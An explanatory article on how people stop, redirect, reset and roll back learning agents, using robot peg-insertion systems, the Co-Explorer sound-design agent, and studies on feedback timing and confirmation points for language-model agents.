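# Human control over a learning agent's exploration: stopping, redirecting, resetting and rolling back

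## What a learning agent does and what each control changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its later choices accordingly. In a simulation, such a learning agent can fail a million times without harming anyone. On a physical robot, or in any task where a person has to live with the results, somebody usually watches and wants to be able to stop the agent, redirect it, put the scene back as it was, wipe what the agent has learned, or return to an earlier point. These controls act on different parts of the system, so using the wrong one can erase an hour of learning or leave a bad habit in place.

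### A peg and a hole

A robot arm learning to push a peg into a hole is about the smallest example that has all the parts. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained an arm on this task in *RLIF*. The arm received ten commands a second, and each attempt lasted at most 50 commands (five seconds). A person supervised and could take over with a 3D mouse.

The agent reads the *state* ten times a second. The state is the information it has about the situation, such as camera images and the gripper's position. The agent then picks an *action*, here a small movement of the gripper. The arm moves, and the agent receives a new state and a *reward*, the numerical score. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, and learning means improving the policy to increase the total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) writes the goal as the expected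 sum of rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The obvious reward for the peg task is 1 when the peg is in and 0 otherwise, but something has to detect that the peg is in. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate image classifier to detect success for their system, HIL-SERL, which learned to seat memory cards and plug in USB connectors. They trained the classifier on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and its accuracy generally exceeded 95%.

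A reward that comes only at the end doesn't show which earlier moves led to it, so the agent estimates the value of each action. The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from there on. Suppose the peg can be in three places (beside the hole, above it, or resting on the rim) and the right moves are across, down and push. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each new estimate replaces the old one. The first time the agent succeeds by chance, the value of pushing at the rim becomes 1 and nothing else changes. On the second success, the value of moving down becomes 0.9, since it leads to a state worth 1. On the third, the value of moving across becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Murphy works through the same numbers for a small corridor. Each success updates the value of only one more move, which partly explains why learning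 from a success-only reward is slow and why people want to help.

### Exploration

None of this happens unless the agent first succeeds by chance. *Exploration* means taking actions whose value the agent does not yet know, in order to learn it. Under the simplest method, the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0, the agent never experiments, and if ε is 1, it never uses what it has learned. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time, because half of its random picks also land on that action.

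The rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the two estimates are. In an example from Murphy, the split stays at 95 to 5 whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration, a common alternative that favours actions according to their estimated value, gives almost 100 to 0 in the first case and 55 to 45 in the second. Some of the rule's random moves also drive the peg sideways into the rim, so a robot needs a low-level controller that keeps even random commands safe. Designers can also shrink ε as training goes on.

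The person with the mouse can't tell a random move from a mistaken one by watching. Random moves go away on their own as ε shrinks, but a mistaken belief about the hole stays until experience or feedback corrects it.

### Learning from what the agent did, or from something else

An agent that explores behaves worse than the best policy it knows, so there are two behaviours whose value it could learn. After moving from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both shift the old estimate Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target value. The learning rate sets how far; in the peg example above it was the whole way. The algorithms differ in the target. Sarsa uses

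$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next, random or not. Q-learning uses the best-looking next action instead:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour the agent carries out, including its experiments. Q-learning learns the value of the best behaviour known so far, whatever the agent does, so it is called *off-policy*. If the peg has just come down onto the rim and the ε-greedy rule then picks a useless sideways nudge with a value of 0, Sarsa's target for the move down is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Q-learning uses the value of the best known action instead, which is 1, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

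A teaching example from Drake University shows the difference. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step carries a penalty of 1, stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start, and ε is 0.1. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and an exploratory step sometimes takes the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer path farther from the edge because its values include those falls. Which is better depends on whether the agent will still be exploring when somebody relies on it.

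A person who grabs the mouse supplies actions that the policy did not choose, but an off-policy learner can still learn from them, just as it can from old logs. It can also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) from which the agent learns repeatedly. Replay lets the agent learn more from each attempt. Murphy explains that it also steadies training, since the examples in a batch no longer need to be neighbouring moments of one attempt. Replay requires an off-policy method because the buffer holds steps taken under older policies. However, when off-policy learning is combined with neural networks and values estimated from other estimates, training can become unstable and the estimates can grow without limit, so designers need extra mechanisms to prevent this.

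HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) keeps two buffers. When a person intervenes, the robot carries out their action instead of the policy's. The system stores human actions in both buffers and the policy's own actions in only one. The learner draws half of every batch from each buffer, so human corrections count for more than their share of the data. *ReF-HIL*, by a separate group at Tsinghua University (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), stores every executed step and marks whether control was human or autonomous. Starting from 20 demonstrations, their arm reached 90% success at picking up a plug and inserting it into a power strip after about 41 minutes of active training. Such figures don't transfer well between laboratories. HIL-SERL reached 100% on its own USB task in two and a half hours, but 0% on the plug task when the Tsinghua group ran it.

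### Four things a control can change

A person might want to alter four things in such a system: the agent's next action, the state of the world (where the peg is, whether the hole is clear), the experience stored in the buffer, and the learned policy with the values behind it. People can see the action and the world change on the workbench, but they can't see changes to the experience and the policy, which are in the computer.

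| Control | Next action | State of the world | Stored experience | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts | Stays as the halt leaves it | Stays; the designer decides whether to store the halted step | Stays, unless the agent trains on the halted step |
| Redirect | Follows the person's command or signal | Changes only through the new action | Usually gains the person's input | Changes later, if the learner uses that input |
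| Environment reset | Begins a new attempt | Returns to a starting state | Stays | Stays |
| Memory reset | Comes from an untrained policy | Stays | Empty afterwards | Starts again untrained |
| Rollback | Continues from the checkpoint, a saved earlier state | Returns, if the checkpoint covers it | Returns, if the checkpoint covers it | Returns, if the checkpoint covers it |

Stopping an agent's actions does not necessarily stop its learning. In HIL-SERL, one process drives the robot arm while a separate process learns, and the two exchange data as they run. If a person halts the arm, the learner can keep training on the data in its buffer, so the policy that resumes may differ from the one the person stopped. Designers also have to decide what the agent should learn from the halted step, because a careless choice can distort its value estimates.

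Redirection ranges from a hint to a full takeover, in which the person acts in the agent's place for a time and then hands control back. It doesn't necessarily teach the agent anything. If the designer lets a command move the gripper once but keeps that command out of the buffer the agent learns from, the agent will probably make the same mistake on the next attempt.

Environment resets and memory resets are easy to confuse, but their effects are nearly opposite. An environment reset puts the objects back and leaves the agent's learning intact. These resets are routine in robot training. In HIL-SERL, a scripted motion or a person does the reset before each attempt. A memory reset discards what the agent has learned and leaves its surroundings unchanged. If somebody triggers one while the peg is half in the hole, the arm continues from there with an untrained policy, in a position where random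 moves are risky. Rollback restores only what the checkpoint holds. A saved copy of the policy brings back the agent's earlier skill but does not repair a bent pin.

### Waiting or carrying on

All five controls depend on what the agent does while the person is deciding. In *sequential operation*, the agent takes one step, then waits for the person's feedback before taking the next. In *continuous operation*, it keeps acting whether or not the person responds. Some systems offer both, including the Co-Explorer, a sound-design agent that Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues built with and for professional users (*Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, 2019).

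Waiting for a person to judge each command takes up that person's time and slows learning. At ten commands a second, 41 minutes of training involves about 24,600 commands. If the arm paused for two seconds after each one, training would take more than thirteen hours longer, and someone would have to be present throughout. Fast tasks can't be paused for review. HIL-SERL also learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues judged live human correction impractical for that task, so they supplied 30 demonstrations in advance.

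If the agent carries on instead, its errors accumulate. A slightly wrong move puts the peg where the agent has less experience, so its next move is likely to be worse. RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, cites a theoretical result about agents that only copy demonstrations. Their shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length, but only in proportion to the length if an expert supplies corrections in the situations the agent gets into. Doubling the length of an attempt would then quadruple the shortfall without corrections and double it with them. This result concerns imitation, whereas an agent that learns from reward can in time find its own way out, though the peg grinds against the rim until it does.

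Feedback also becomes ambiguous. A person who needs half a second to react to a bad move will press the button five moves later. Deciding which past actions the feedback refers to is called *credit assignment*, and robot systems tend to use a fixed rule for it. RLIF puts a penalty of −1 on the step before the person intervenes. In ReF-HIL, Luo and colleagues lower the values of up to ten preceding steps, which cover one second. Neither rule depends on what the person objected to, so it can penalize a harmless move when the person reacts slowly, or several good moves when the window is wide.

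Human-in-the-loop robot training mostly uses the continuous option, with the operator intervening during the run. Luo and colleagues observed with HIL-SERL that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, intervening often early on and less later. They report this from experience running the system, so it is a reasonable default but has not been measured to be optimal.

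### Agents with fixed weights

Most language-model agents in use in 2026, the ones that write code or operate a browser for people, learn differently from the peg-inserting arm. Developers train the underlying model, often with reinforcement learning, and then release it with fixed weights, the numbers in the neural network that store what it learned in training. While working, the agent adapts through its context (the text of the current session) and through notes it saves and rereads later.

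Stopping and rollback apply fully to these agents, which act step by step on files, web pages and accounts, so a user may want to halt them or undo what they did. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 publicly available agent systems and found that interruption and takeover were recurring interface features. They point out that these controls are only as good as the way the system handles an action already in progress, which it might abort at once or finish first, and any rollback needed afterwards. The same problem arises when a user stops a robot arm with a peg halfway into a hole.

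Control over learning is only partial. Some of the systems that Feng and colleagues analysed let users inspect, correct and delete what the agent has stored about them, and these edits can change what the agent does next time. Deleting every note is the closest thing to a memory reset, but it only returns the agent to the state in which the developer released it, with all the habits it acquired in training. Changing those habits takes further training.

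## A worked case: the Co-Explorer, an agent that can wait or run on

The Co-Explorer starts each session untrained, unlike a released language model, and learns from its user's feedback. Scurto and colleagues designed it for people who make sounds with software synthesizers. These programs can have dozens of knobs, many tied to technical details of the synthesis, so it's hard to predict how turning one will change the sound. The Co-Explorer turns the knobs while the person listens.

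The terms from the peg example also apply here. The state is the current setting of all the knobs, an action moves one knob up or down by one step, and the reward is the person's feedback. But there is no set goal like the hole. Sound designers often start without a target and work out what they want by listening, so no classifier could detect success. Scurto and colleagues therefore wanted an agent that explores in interesting ways while a person steers it, rather than a fully trained agent that somebody could reuse later.

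The researchers built two prototypes and worked with 14 people in all, including composers, musicians, sound designers and teachers. The first prototype could only wait for feedback, while the second, the Co-Explorer, could also continue on its own.

### The pilot: one move per click

Four experts spent about two hours each on the pilot. They began with ordinary on-screen knobs and no agent. One always tested each knob in turn over its full range, another always moved knobs at random, and the other two mixed these approaches. All four found that the knobs made exploring harder, and one became frustrated with the 12-knob version and stopped using some of its knobs.

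Participants then worked with the agent, which ran Sarsa, the on-policy algorithm described earlier, on 12 hidden knobs with three positions each. The participant heard a sound and clicked plus or minus, the agent moved one knob, and the participant heard the result. Scurto and colleagues asked participants to click plus when a move brought the sound closer to something they enjoyed and minus when it led away, but did not explain how the agent worked.

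Each participant tried three agents in random order, all untrained at the start. One always moved at random, one always took the move with the highest estimated value, and one did each half the time. In the usual convention, these agents have ε values of 1, 0 and 0.5, respectively. In their account of the pilot, Scurto and colleagues instead define ε as the probability of taking the move with the highest estimated value, so their agent with ε = 1 never explores.

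The four people spent an average of 5.9 minutes with each agent. Three of them clicked every 2.6 seconds, and about 45% of their clicks were positive. The fourth clicked every 0.9 seconds, and only 17% were positive. Since the agent moved once per click, the fourth person's agent moved almost three times as fast as the others'.

A click therefore both judged the last move and requested the next one, and people soon used the buttons for their own purposes. One participant pressed minus to mean "change sound". Another sometimes clicked without an opinion, to see whether anything would happen. Sarsa treats every click as a reward, so it learns from these clicks as if they were real judgements.

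At first the participants liked it. They said they forgot about the synthesizer's parameters and concentrated on the sound, and three of them adapted their own exploration to the agent's. But they soon became frustrated. All four judged that the agents did not always react properly to feedback, and one complained that after several dislikes in a row the agent "keeps straight into it". Three of the four could not tell the three agents apart, and only one noticed that one of the agents was random.

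Scurto and colleagues suggest two reasons: Sarsa was not designed for this kind of task, and people had too few ways to act on the agent (for instance, they could not undo a move). A more specific cause may be the size of the problem. Twelve knobs with three positions each give 3¹² = 531,441 settings. Each setting allows 16 moves on average, so the agent has about 8.5 million values to learn. A person who clicks every 2.6 seconds for 5.9 minutes gives it only about 136 pieces of feedback.

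In basic Sarsa with a table of values, each click changes the value of one move from one setting. The change matters only if the agent returns to that setting, which it seldom will because there are half a million settings. After a dislike, the agent is usually in a setting where it has learned nothing, so undoing the disliked move has no higher estimated value than any other move. If it breaks ties at random, even the agent that never experiments will wander almost at random for the whole session. Three participants could not tell the agents apart, possibly because the agents sounded very similar.

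The participants wanted to lead the exploration. They asked for stronger and weaker forms of feedback, so they could distinguish "I like" from "I really like". They wanted to send the agent back to an earlier sound or to an unvisited one, to take over the knobs at times, and to have the agent move more precisely and react more directly. One participant suggested that the agent act continuously instead of waiting, using both past and current feedback.

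### From a table to a prediction of feedback

The Co-Explorer controls ten knobs with about a hundred positions each, so one move changes a knob by 1% of its range. A table is out of the question at that size. Scurto and colleagues used Deep TAMER, an existing algorithm for learning from human feedback, in which a neural network predicts what feedback the person would give to each move. The agent then mostly picks the move with the highest prediction. Training reduces the error

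$$u\,\big[R - \hat{R}(s,a)\big]^2$$

where R is the person's feedback (+1 or −1), R̂(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s, and u is a weight that reflects how likely the feedback is to refer to that move.

Unlike Sarsa's target, this formula has no term for the value of the next action, so the agent seeks immediate approval and won't plan a route through dull sounds to reach a good one. That would be a serious weakness in a robot that has to insert a peg. Scurto and colleagues accepted it because someone exploring may have several goals, change them, or click by mistake, and planning far ahead from such feedback makes little sense.

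The network also addresses the problem with the table. A dislike in one setting lowers the predictions for similar settings, so it can affect the next move even if the agent has never visited those settings. The Co-Explorer keeps a replay buffer of past feedback.

Exploration changed as well. The exploratory moves now head toward settings the agent has seldom visited. ε, here in its usual sense, starts at 0.1 and decays toward 0. The agent also receives a bonus for novelty,

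$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N + C}}$$

where N is an estimate of how often it has visited the setting, β is 1 and C is 0.01. An estimate of zero gives a bonus of 10 and an estimate of one gives about 1, the same size as a click. On paper, then, the pull toward new territory can be stronger than the person's feedback early in a session. At least one workshop participant liked the result and found that it added something that random functions, often very frustrating, did not.

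### Which controls train the agent

Scurto and colleagues turned the pilot's requests into a set of controls. Some of them teach the agent, and others only move it.

| Control | What it does | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding feedback | Marks the agent's direction as one to keep or avoid | Trains the network on the latest moves |
| Zone feedback | Marks the current setting as interesting or uninteresting | Trains the network on the moves that lead into that setting |
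| Go back | Returns the knobs to a setting in the history | None |
| Change zone | Jumps to a little-visited setting | None directly |
| Start autonomous exploration | Lets the agent make ten moves a second without waiting | No new feedback, but the network keeps training on old feedback |
| Stop autonomous exploration | Makes the agent wait for feedback before each move | Pauses training until the agent acts again |
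| Direct manipulation | Lets the person turn the knobs | None, unless the person then gives zone feedback |
| Memory reset | Erases stored feedback and the agent's path, and loads a new network | Removes everything learned |

The split between guiding and zone feedback comes from the pilot, where two participants pointed out that disliking a sound compared with the previous one is different from disliking it altogether. Guiding feedback expresses the first and zone feedback the second. The name "guiding" is slightly misleading. The person may mean "keep going that way", but the learner spreads the score over the last few moves, to allow for the person's delay.

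One press of the zone control labels every single move that leads into a given setting. With ten knobs, there are up to 20 such moves, one from above and one from below for each knob. A positive label attracts the agent to the setting, and a negative label repels it.

Going back changes only the sound, so an agent that has drifted toward ugly sounds may well drift the same way again. Scurto and colleagues deliberately separated these commands from learning. A person can therefore go back to compare two sounds without implying that the later one was bad, which the pilot's two buttons did not allow.

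In response to the change-zone command, the agent samples settings and jumps to the one it estimates is least familiar. The jump doesn't signal approval or disapproval, but it indirectly affects later exploration. The agent's moves after the jump update its record of where it has been, and that record shapes how it explores.

During autonomous exploration, the agent keeps changing even if the user only listens. It makes about 600 moves a minute, and once it has collected enough feedback, it retrains on a sample of the old feedback after each move that gets no new response. Stopping the agent also stops this training, because the published algorithm, unlike HIL-SERL, acts and trains in a single loop.

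Scurto and colleagues also considered letting people adjust the agent's speed and precision, but dropped the idea after preliminary tests. Several workshop participants later asked for a slower agent.

### Twelve professionals and 25 minutes

Twelve professionals, two of whom had also been in the pilot, then used the Co-Explorer in a workshop of about three hours. This time Scurto and colleagues explained the controls and how the agent worked. The first task was to explore an unfamiliar set of sounds for 25 minutes, starting with an untrained agent, and then choose five that represented the whole range.

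Participants ran the agent autonomously for an average of 13 of the 25 minutes (SD 4.7 minutes). Ten of them ran it in short slices averaging 50 seconds, and the other two used one long run each, of 9 and 21 minutes. The averages imply roughly 15 slices per person among the ten, so they started and stopped the agent routinely and seldom as an emergency measure.

In the remaining 12 minutes, people used sequential operation, but they also turned knobs by hand and moved through the history while the agent was stopped. Scurto and colleagues do not report how much time went to each. People used autonomous exploration a lot when they had it, but these figures don't show whether they preferred it to an agent that waits.

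Participants gave between 54 and 1,489 guiding signals each over 25 minutes, which is from one every 28 seconds to about one per second. On average, 55% were positive. Some of the difference comes from what people thought feedback was for. One participant was reluctant to interrupt when the agent seemed to be going the right way, and felt he should take time to see where it went. Another used feedback simply to get another direction, without any value judgement. The Co-Explorer processes both people's signals in the same way, even though the first person's silence may mean approval and the second person's negative feedback may not reflect any opinion of the sound.

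Participants used zone feedback less often, between 10 and 233 times each, and 72% of it was positive. Two participants found negative zones counter-intuitive, and one of them worried that a negative label might permanently close off part of the space. That fear is reasonable when the interface doesn't show how much of the space a label affects or how to withdraw it.

Participants used the change-zone command 14 to 90 times each, and all of them judged it effective for finding diverse sounds. They also agreed that positive zone labels worked well with going back through the history. One described labelling a batch of interesting sounds, going back to compare them, and then moving on to other zones. Several preferred the knobs for small corrections, because when a sound plainly had too much of something, turning a knob was quicker than waiting for the agent to learn the problem.

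Three participants wanted the agent to react more quickly to feedback, and one of them could not feel that it was contributing. Five wanted it to move more slowly so that they could guide it more precisely. These requests are compatible. The agent makes ten moves a second, so a person can hardly single out one to judge, and each move shifts one knob by only 1%, so a change of course can take a while to become audible. Slowing the agent would make individual moves easier to judge, but changes of course would take even longer to hear unless the designer also enlarged its steps.

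### Who leads

The second task was more open. Participants had 30 minutes to make two sounds for each of four pictures, using a different set of synthesizer parameters and again starting from an untrained agent. They found the Co-Explorer easier to work with than in the first task. One thought it suited a subjective, abstract task better than the more quantitative job of sampling a range of sounds.

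Scurto and colleagues plotted each person's path through the knob settings, compressed to two dimensions, to see how people shared the work with the agent. Smooth lines indicated the agent moving step by step, and the researchers interpreted large gaps as moments when the person took the lead. They describe a range of working styles between two extremes.

In *user-as-leader* work, the person first maps the space by jumping between zones and labelling good settings, then returns to those settings to make variations by hand or with short autonomous runs. One participant who worked this way said her job requires finding what works best as quickly as possible, which leaves little time for listening to an agent explore. In *agent-as-leader* work, the agent runs for long periods while the person gives guiding feedback and occasionally chooses a new starting point. A participant who worked in this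 style said he had not looked for the best sound and had let himself be pushed around more than in his usual practice. Others alternated between the two styles.

The plots are weaker evidence than the participants' accounts. A change-zone command produces a large gap, but the person only decides when to jump and the agent chooses where, so it's not obvious who is leading.

Participants also differed in when they reset the agent's memory. Four never reset it and worked on all the pictures with whatever it had learned. Three reset it for each atmosphere they saw in the pictures. A reset makes sense when the old feedback no longer fits the goal, but it also discards feedback that still applies. The Co-Explorer had no way to save an agent's memory and return to it later. Participants asked for ways to manage several memories and to transfer what an agent had learned to another set of sounds.

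### Nobody compared waiting with running on

The two prototypes differed in too many ways to show that waiting made the first agent frustrating or that running on made the Co-Explorer pleasing. The Co-Explorer also had a different learning algorithm, finer control over fewer knobs, several new commands, and a visible history, and its users had been told how it worked. Any of these changes could account for the better reception. The switch from a table to a neural network probably mattered a great deal, since the first agent could barely learn from feedback.

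The step size alone makes the Co-Explorer a poor test of sequential operation. When the agent waits, one click moves a knob by 1% of its range, compared with half the range in the pilot. At the pilot's usual pace of 2.6 seconds per click, moving a knob from one end to the other would take more than four minutes. People may have run the agent autonomously because clicking had become so slow. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm and knobs in both modes and give the waiting agent steps large enough to hear.

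Scurto and colleagues wanted design ideas rather than that comparison, and four experts and a long interview are a sensible choice for that purpose. But the workshop evidence consists of logs, journals and group discussion. Nobody measured trust or perceived control on a scale, so remarks such as one participant's that he didn't feel manipulated by the system can't be compared across modes or people.

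The paper's appendix reports a more controlled follow-up on a different question. Fourteen people with varying backgrounds in sound design alternated between ordinary knobs and the Co-Explorer with guiding feedback, using each three times. They then rated both from 1 to 5 on pairs of adjectives. The Co-Explorer scored higher on the group that included "inventive", "creative" and "exciting" (F = 4.95, p < 0.05). The knobs scored higher on the group that included "clear", "supportive" and "efficient", with much stronger statistical evidence (F = 22.1, p < 0.001). Ratings of enjoyment did not differ significantly.

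The ratings describe how inventive the interface seemed, and nobody assessed the sounds people made with it. Scurto and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the ratings as proof that guiding the agent supports creativity better than knobs do. Everyone also used the knobs first, and every participant already had experience with such interfaces, which may have favoured the knobs on clarity. The length of the sessions is uncertain too, because six turns of five minutes make 30 minutes and the paper gives the total as 18. I expect the study's less flattering result to hold up, that people find an agent they steer by feedback less clear and less efficient than direct control.

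Feedback seems to make an audible difference. In a separate study, Scurto and colleagues found that users could tell the difference between an agent that learned from their feedback and one that moved at random. They suspect that people notice the agent's overall path through the sounds more than the details of its exploration method.

### Later versions, from a demo to a street festival

Other artists have since reused the Co-Explorer's code. In *Towards Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Visi and Tanaka connected the agent to an instrument that people play by moving a phone. The agent proposes a way of linking movement to sound, the person plays with it for as long as they like, and the agent proposes another after they give feedback. This is sequential operation, but the wait is only a small drawback because the person spends it playing.

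Eight people tried the instrument at a workshop and filled in a short questionnaire. They gave high scores for fun, surprise and discovery, but relatively low ones for whether their feedback had helped them get results they liked better. The pilot's complaint about weak reactions to feedback therefore came up again with an agent that used the newer algorithm and waited. Visi and Tanaka point out that the agent needs many rounds of feedback to learn, which a short demo doesn't allow.

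Their interface also has an "explore" button, implemented as negative zone feedback, that moves the agent to a different region. They suggest pressing it when the user is satisfied with the current proposals and wants to try something new. If this feedback trains the agent as it does in the original Co-Explorer, a satisfied user who presses the button teaches the agent to avoid the region they just enjoyed. The separate change-zone command avoids this problem.

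Over longer use, the person changes as well as the agent. Perreault, Drouin-Trempe and colleagues (2025), in *From Performance to Installation*, adapted the Co-Explorer to control sound and images together, and needed several hours with it to get interesting results. At first they rewarded surprising forms, but they grew tired of seeing the same patterns and began to penalize what they had rewarded. The agent therefore received contradictory feedback, even though each response was sincere when they gave it.

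Over time they intervened less and less, until they mostly watched the agent run without active feedback. They attribute this to the agent's behaviour settling down through training. But they were reflecting on their own practice, without logs or a comparison, so fatigue may also have played a part. Either way, fewer interventions are by themselves poor evidence that an agent has learned what people want.

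The next step was to let the public train the agent. *Riding the Co-Explorers* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and Bevilacqua, 2018) had already proposed an installation that would learn from everyone attending a conference, one person at a time, over several days. Perreault and colleagues tried something similar outdoors with *Trëma*, an installation of lasers, sound and two large round screens at two light festivals in Canada. Visitors could press one button to reward the agent, another to express dislike, and a third to send it to a different zone.

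More than 5,000 people passed by each night. Many of them, especially children, pressed the buttons frantically and at random to see what would happen, without realizing they were training an agent. Perreault and colleagues concluded that the interface did not suit a festival crowd. The change-zone button could still give a passer-by an immediate result, but the other two buttons make sense only to someone who stays long enough to hear the agent adapt.

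A gallery version replaced the buttons with a tablet. It added a slider for every parameter, a switch to assign each parameter to the person or the agent, and a projected graph of how the parameters were changing. A performer could now hold one part of the sound steady by hand while the agent explored the rest. This divided control more finely than stopping or running the whole agent.

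## Choosing when the agent waits and when it acts on its own

When an agent waits, feedback is easier to interpret because the agent has made only one move, and the person can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Waiting takes time, and the Co-Explorer study could not show whether it was worth it. Other researchers have examined each advantage separately, on agents that play games, follow household commands, shop or edit images.

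### Which action a click refers to

The learner can credit each click to the agent's last move in sequential operation, but in continuous operation it has to spread the credit over several recent moves.

Knox and Stone (2009) developed a way to do this, called TAMER, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Like its successor Deep TAMER, which the Co-Explorer uses, TAMER chooses actions by the feedback it predicts for them. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. The agent therefore only has to match each click with something it did a moment ago, rather than trace a late reward back through a whole attempt.

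In the experience of Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER to train agents from human feedback, people can label single actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when the agent takes several actions a second. They did not look for the exact limit. They tested TAMER on a slow task and a fast one. In Tetris, each action placed one piece and took more than a second, so a click could count as a label on one placement. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top, the agent took a new action every 150 milliseconds, so the learner had to spread each click over several recent actions.

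To spread a click, the designer first chooses a probability distribution for how long people take to respond. An action's share of the click is then the probability that the person was responding to it. If the action lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ and the click came at time t, its weight is

$$w = \int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

where f is the probability density of the delay. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, kept that limit and treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely.

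Scurto and colleagues adopted the same 3.8-second window for the Co-Explorer. At ten moves a second, it covers about 38 moves, and each gets a weight of 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026. If the person disliked only one of them, the other 37 are penalized equally. These errors average out when a harmless move also falls within the windows of positive clicks, but that takes many more clicks than labelling one move at a time.

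TAMER and Deep TAMER use the weights differently. TAMER adds up the weighted predictions for the whole window and compares the total with the click, so the click doesn't have to apply to every action in the window. Deep TAMER compares the click with each action's prediction separately, which pulls all 38 predictions toward the same value. Warnell and colleagues think Deep TAMER's method is closer to what people mean by their feedback, but they didn't test this change on its own.

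People can train an agent quickly even when it is unclear which action their feedback refers to. Warnell and colleagues had nine people train an agent to play an Atari bowling game that ran at about 20 steps a second, so each click covered about 76 steps. After 15 minutes, six of the nine had agents that bowled better than they did. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, nine trainers brought their agents to about 66 lines per game by the third game, while a comparable algorithm without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. TAMER's lead over unaided learning was smaller in Mountain Car. Mountain Car's faster pace may be one reason, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell.

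The shape of the window matters too. Warnell and colleagues also tried a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which assumes much quicker reactions (a mean of 0.56 seconds). Agents trained with it learned less well. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the move that mattered. The gamma distribution gives less than 1% of the credit to moves that far back, while the uniform one gives them over half. The comparison involved only 17 people and one game, but the explanation is convincing. A designer should find out whether people respond to the agent's movements or wait for the result, and set the window to match.

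An agent that acts continuously also has to interpret periods when the trainer gives no feedback. TAMER ignores these periods, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback. An agent that waits for the person to respond before acting avoids this problem.

Waiting doesn't help when people change their standards. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. The replay buffer then holds old praise and newer disapproval of the same move. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this by turning feedback into comparisons between moments close together in time, so the learner uses which moment the person preferred rather than the absolute score.

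### Slowing down when unsure

An agent can also slow down instead of stopping. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) built one that moves slowly when it is unsure what to do and quickly when it is confident. The agent appears on screen as a dog in a simple house and receives commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". It keeps a list of tasks the command might mean and acts on the most likely one. Each reward or punishment from the person changes the probabilities of the tasks.

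From these probabilities the agent works out how likely each action is to be the best one, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

which is 0 when one action is certainly best and grows as the probabilities even out. The time per step, in seconds, is

$$T = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1 + e^{-10(H-0.5)}}$$

An agent that is certain which action to take acts about every half second. If it gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, it takes 0.72 seconds per action. If the two are equally likely, it takes 1.81 seconds, and it never takes more than 2 seconds. With Deep TAMER's window, a click would cover about eight actions at the fastest pace and two at the slowest, so slowing down would also make credit assignment more precise.

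Sixty people recruited online each trained two dogs in three houses. Some dogs always took half a second per step, some always took two seconds, and some adapted their speed. The adaptive dogs learned the task in significantly less time than the slow ones and with significantly fewer actions than the fast ones. On a robot, fewer actions mean less wear and fewer mistakes. The share of tasks trained successfully did not differ significantly between conditions. People were also more likely to give explicit feedback while an adaptive dog was moving slowly, which was when the dog most needed it.

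Peng and colleagues conclude that the adaptive agent "dominates" the fixed-speed ones, which is too strong. The adaptive agent was about as quick as the fast agent and about as economical as the slow one, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that two agents are equal.

About 87% of participants had a preference, and 73% of those preferred a constant speed to an adaptive one because they found the agent easier to predict or control. A designer who uses adaptive speed should therefore expect some complaints, even if training goes well. Peng and colleagues told some participants that the dog's behaviour depended on its confidence. Those participants gave more explicit feedback, but their dogs learned no faster.

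This agent was uncertain about what the person wanted, and it never took exploratory actions. An agent that does explore could also slow down just before an experiment, which would give the person time to object. Peng and colleagues did not test that, or an agent that stops completely when unsure.

### When to check an agent's work

Most language-model agents don't update their weights from a user's feedback, so the reason for them to wait is to let the user catch errors. The designer has to choose the *confirmation points*, where the agent stops so the user can check its work. For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use three commercial agents for travel planning, shopping, invoices, image editing and a cooking game. In four of the five tasks, people checked only when the agent had finished, and seven of the eight were dissatisfied with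 that. They didn't want to check every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

People dealt with errors in much the same way across tasks. They checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid everything from that step on. If an early mistake is found only at the end, the agent therefore has to repeat nearly all its work.

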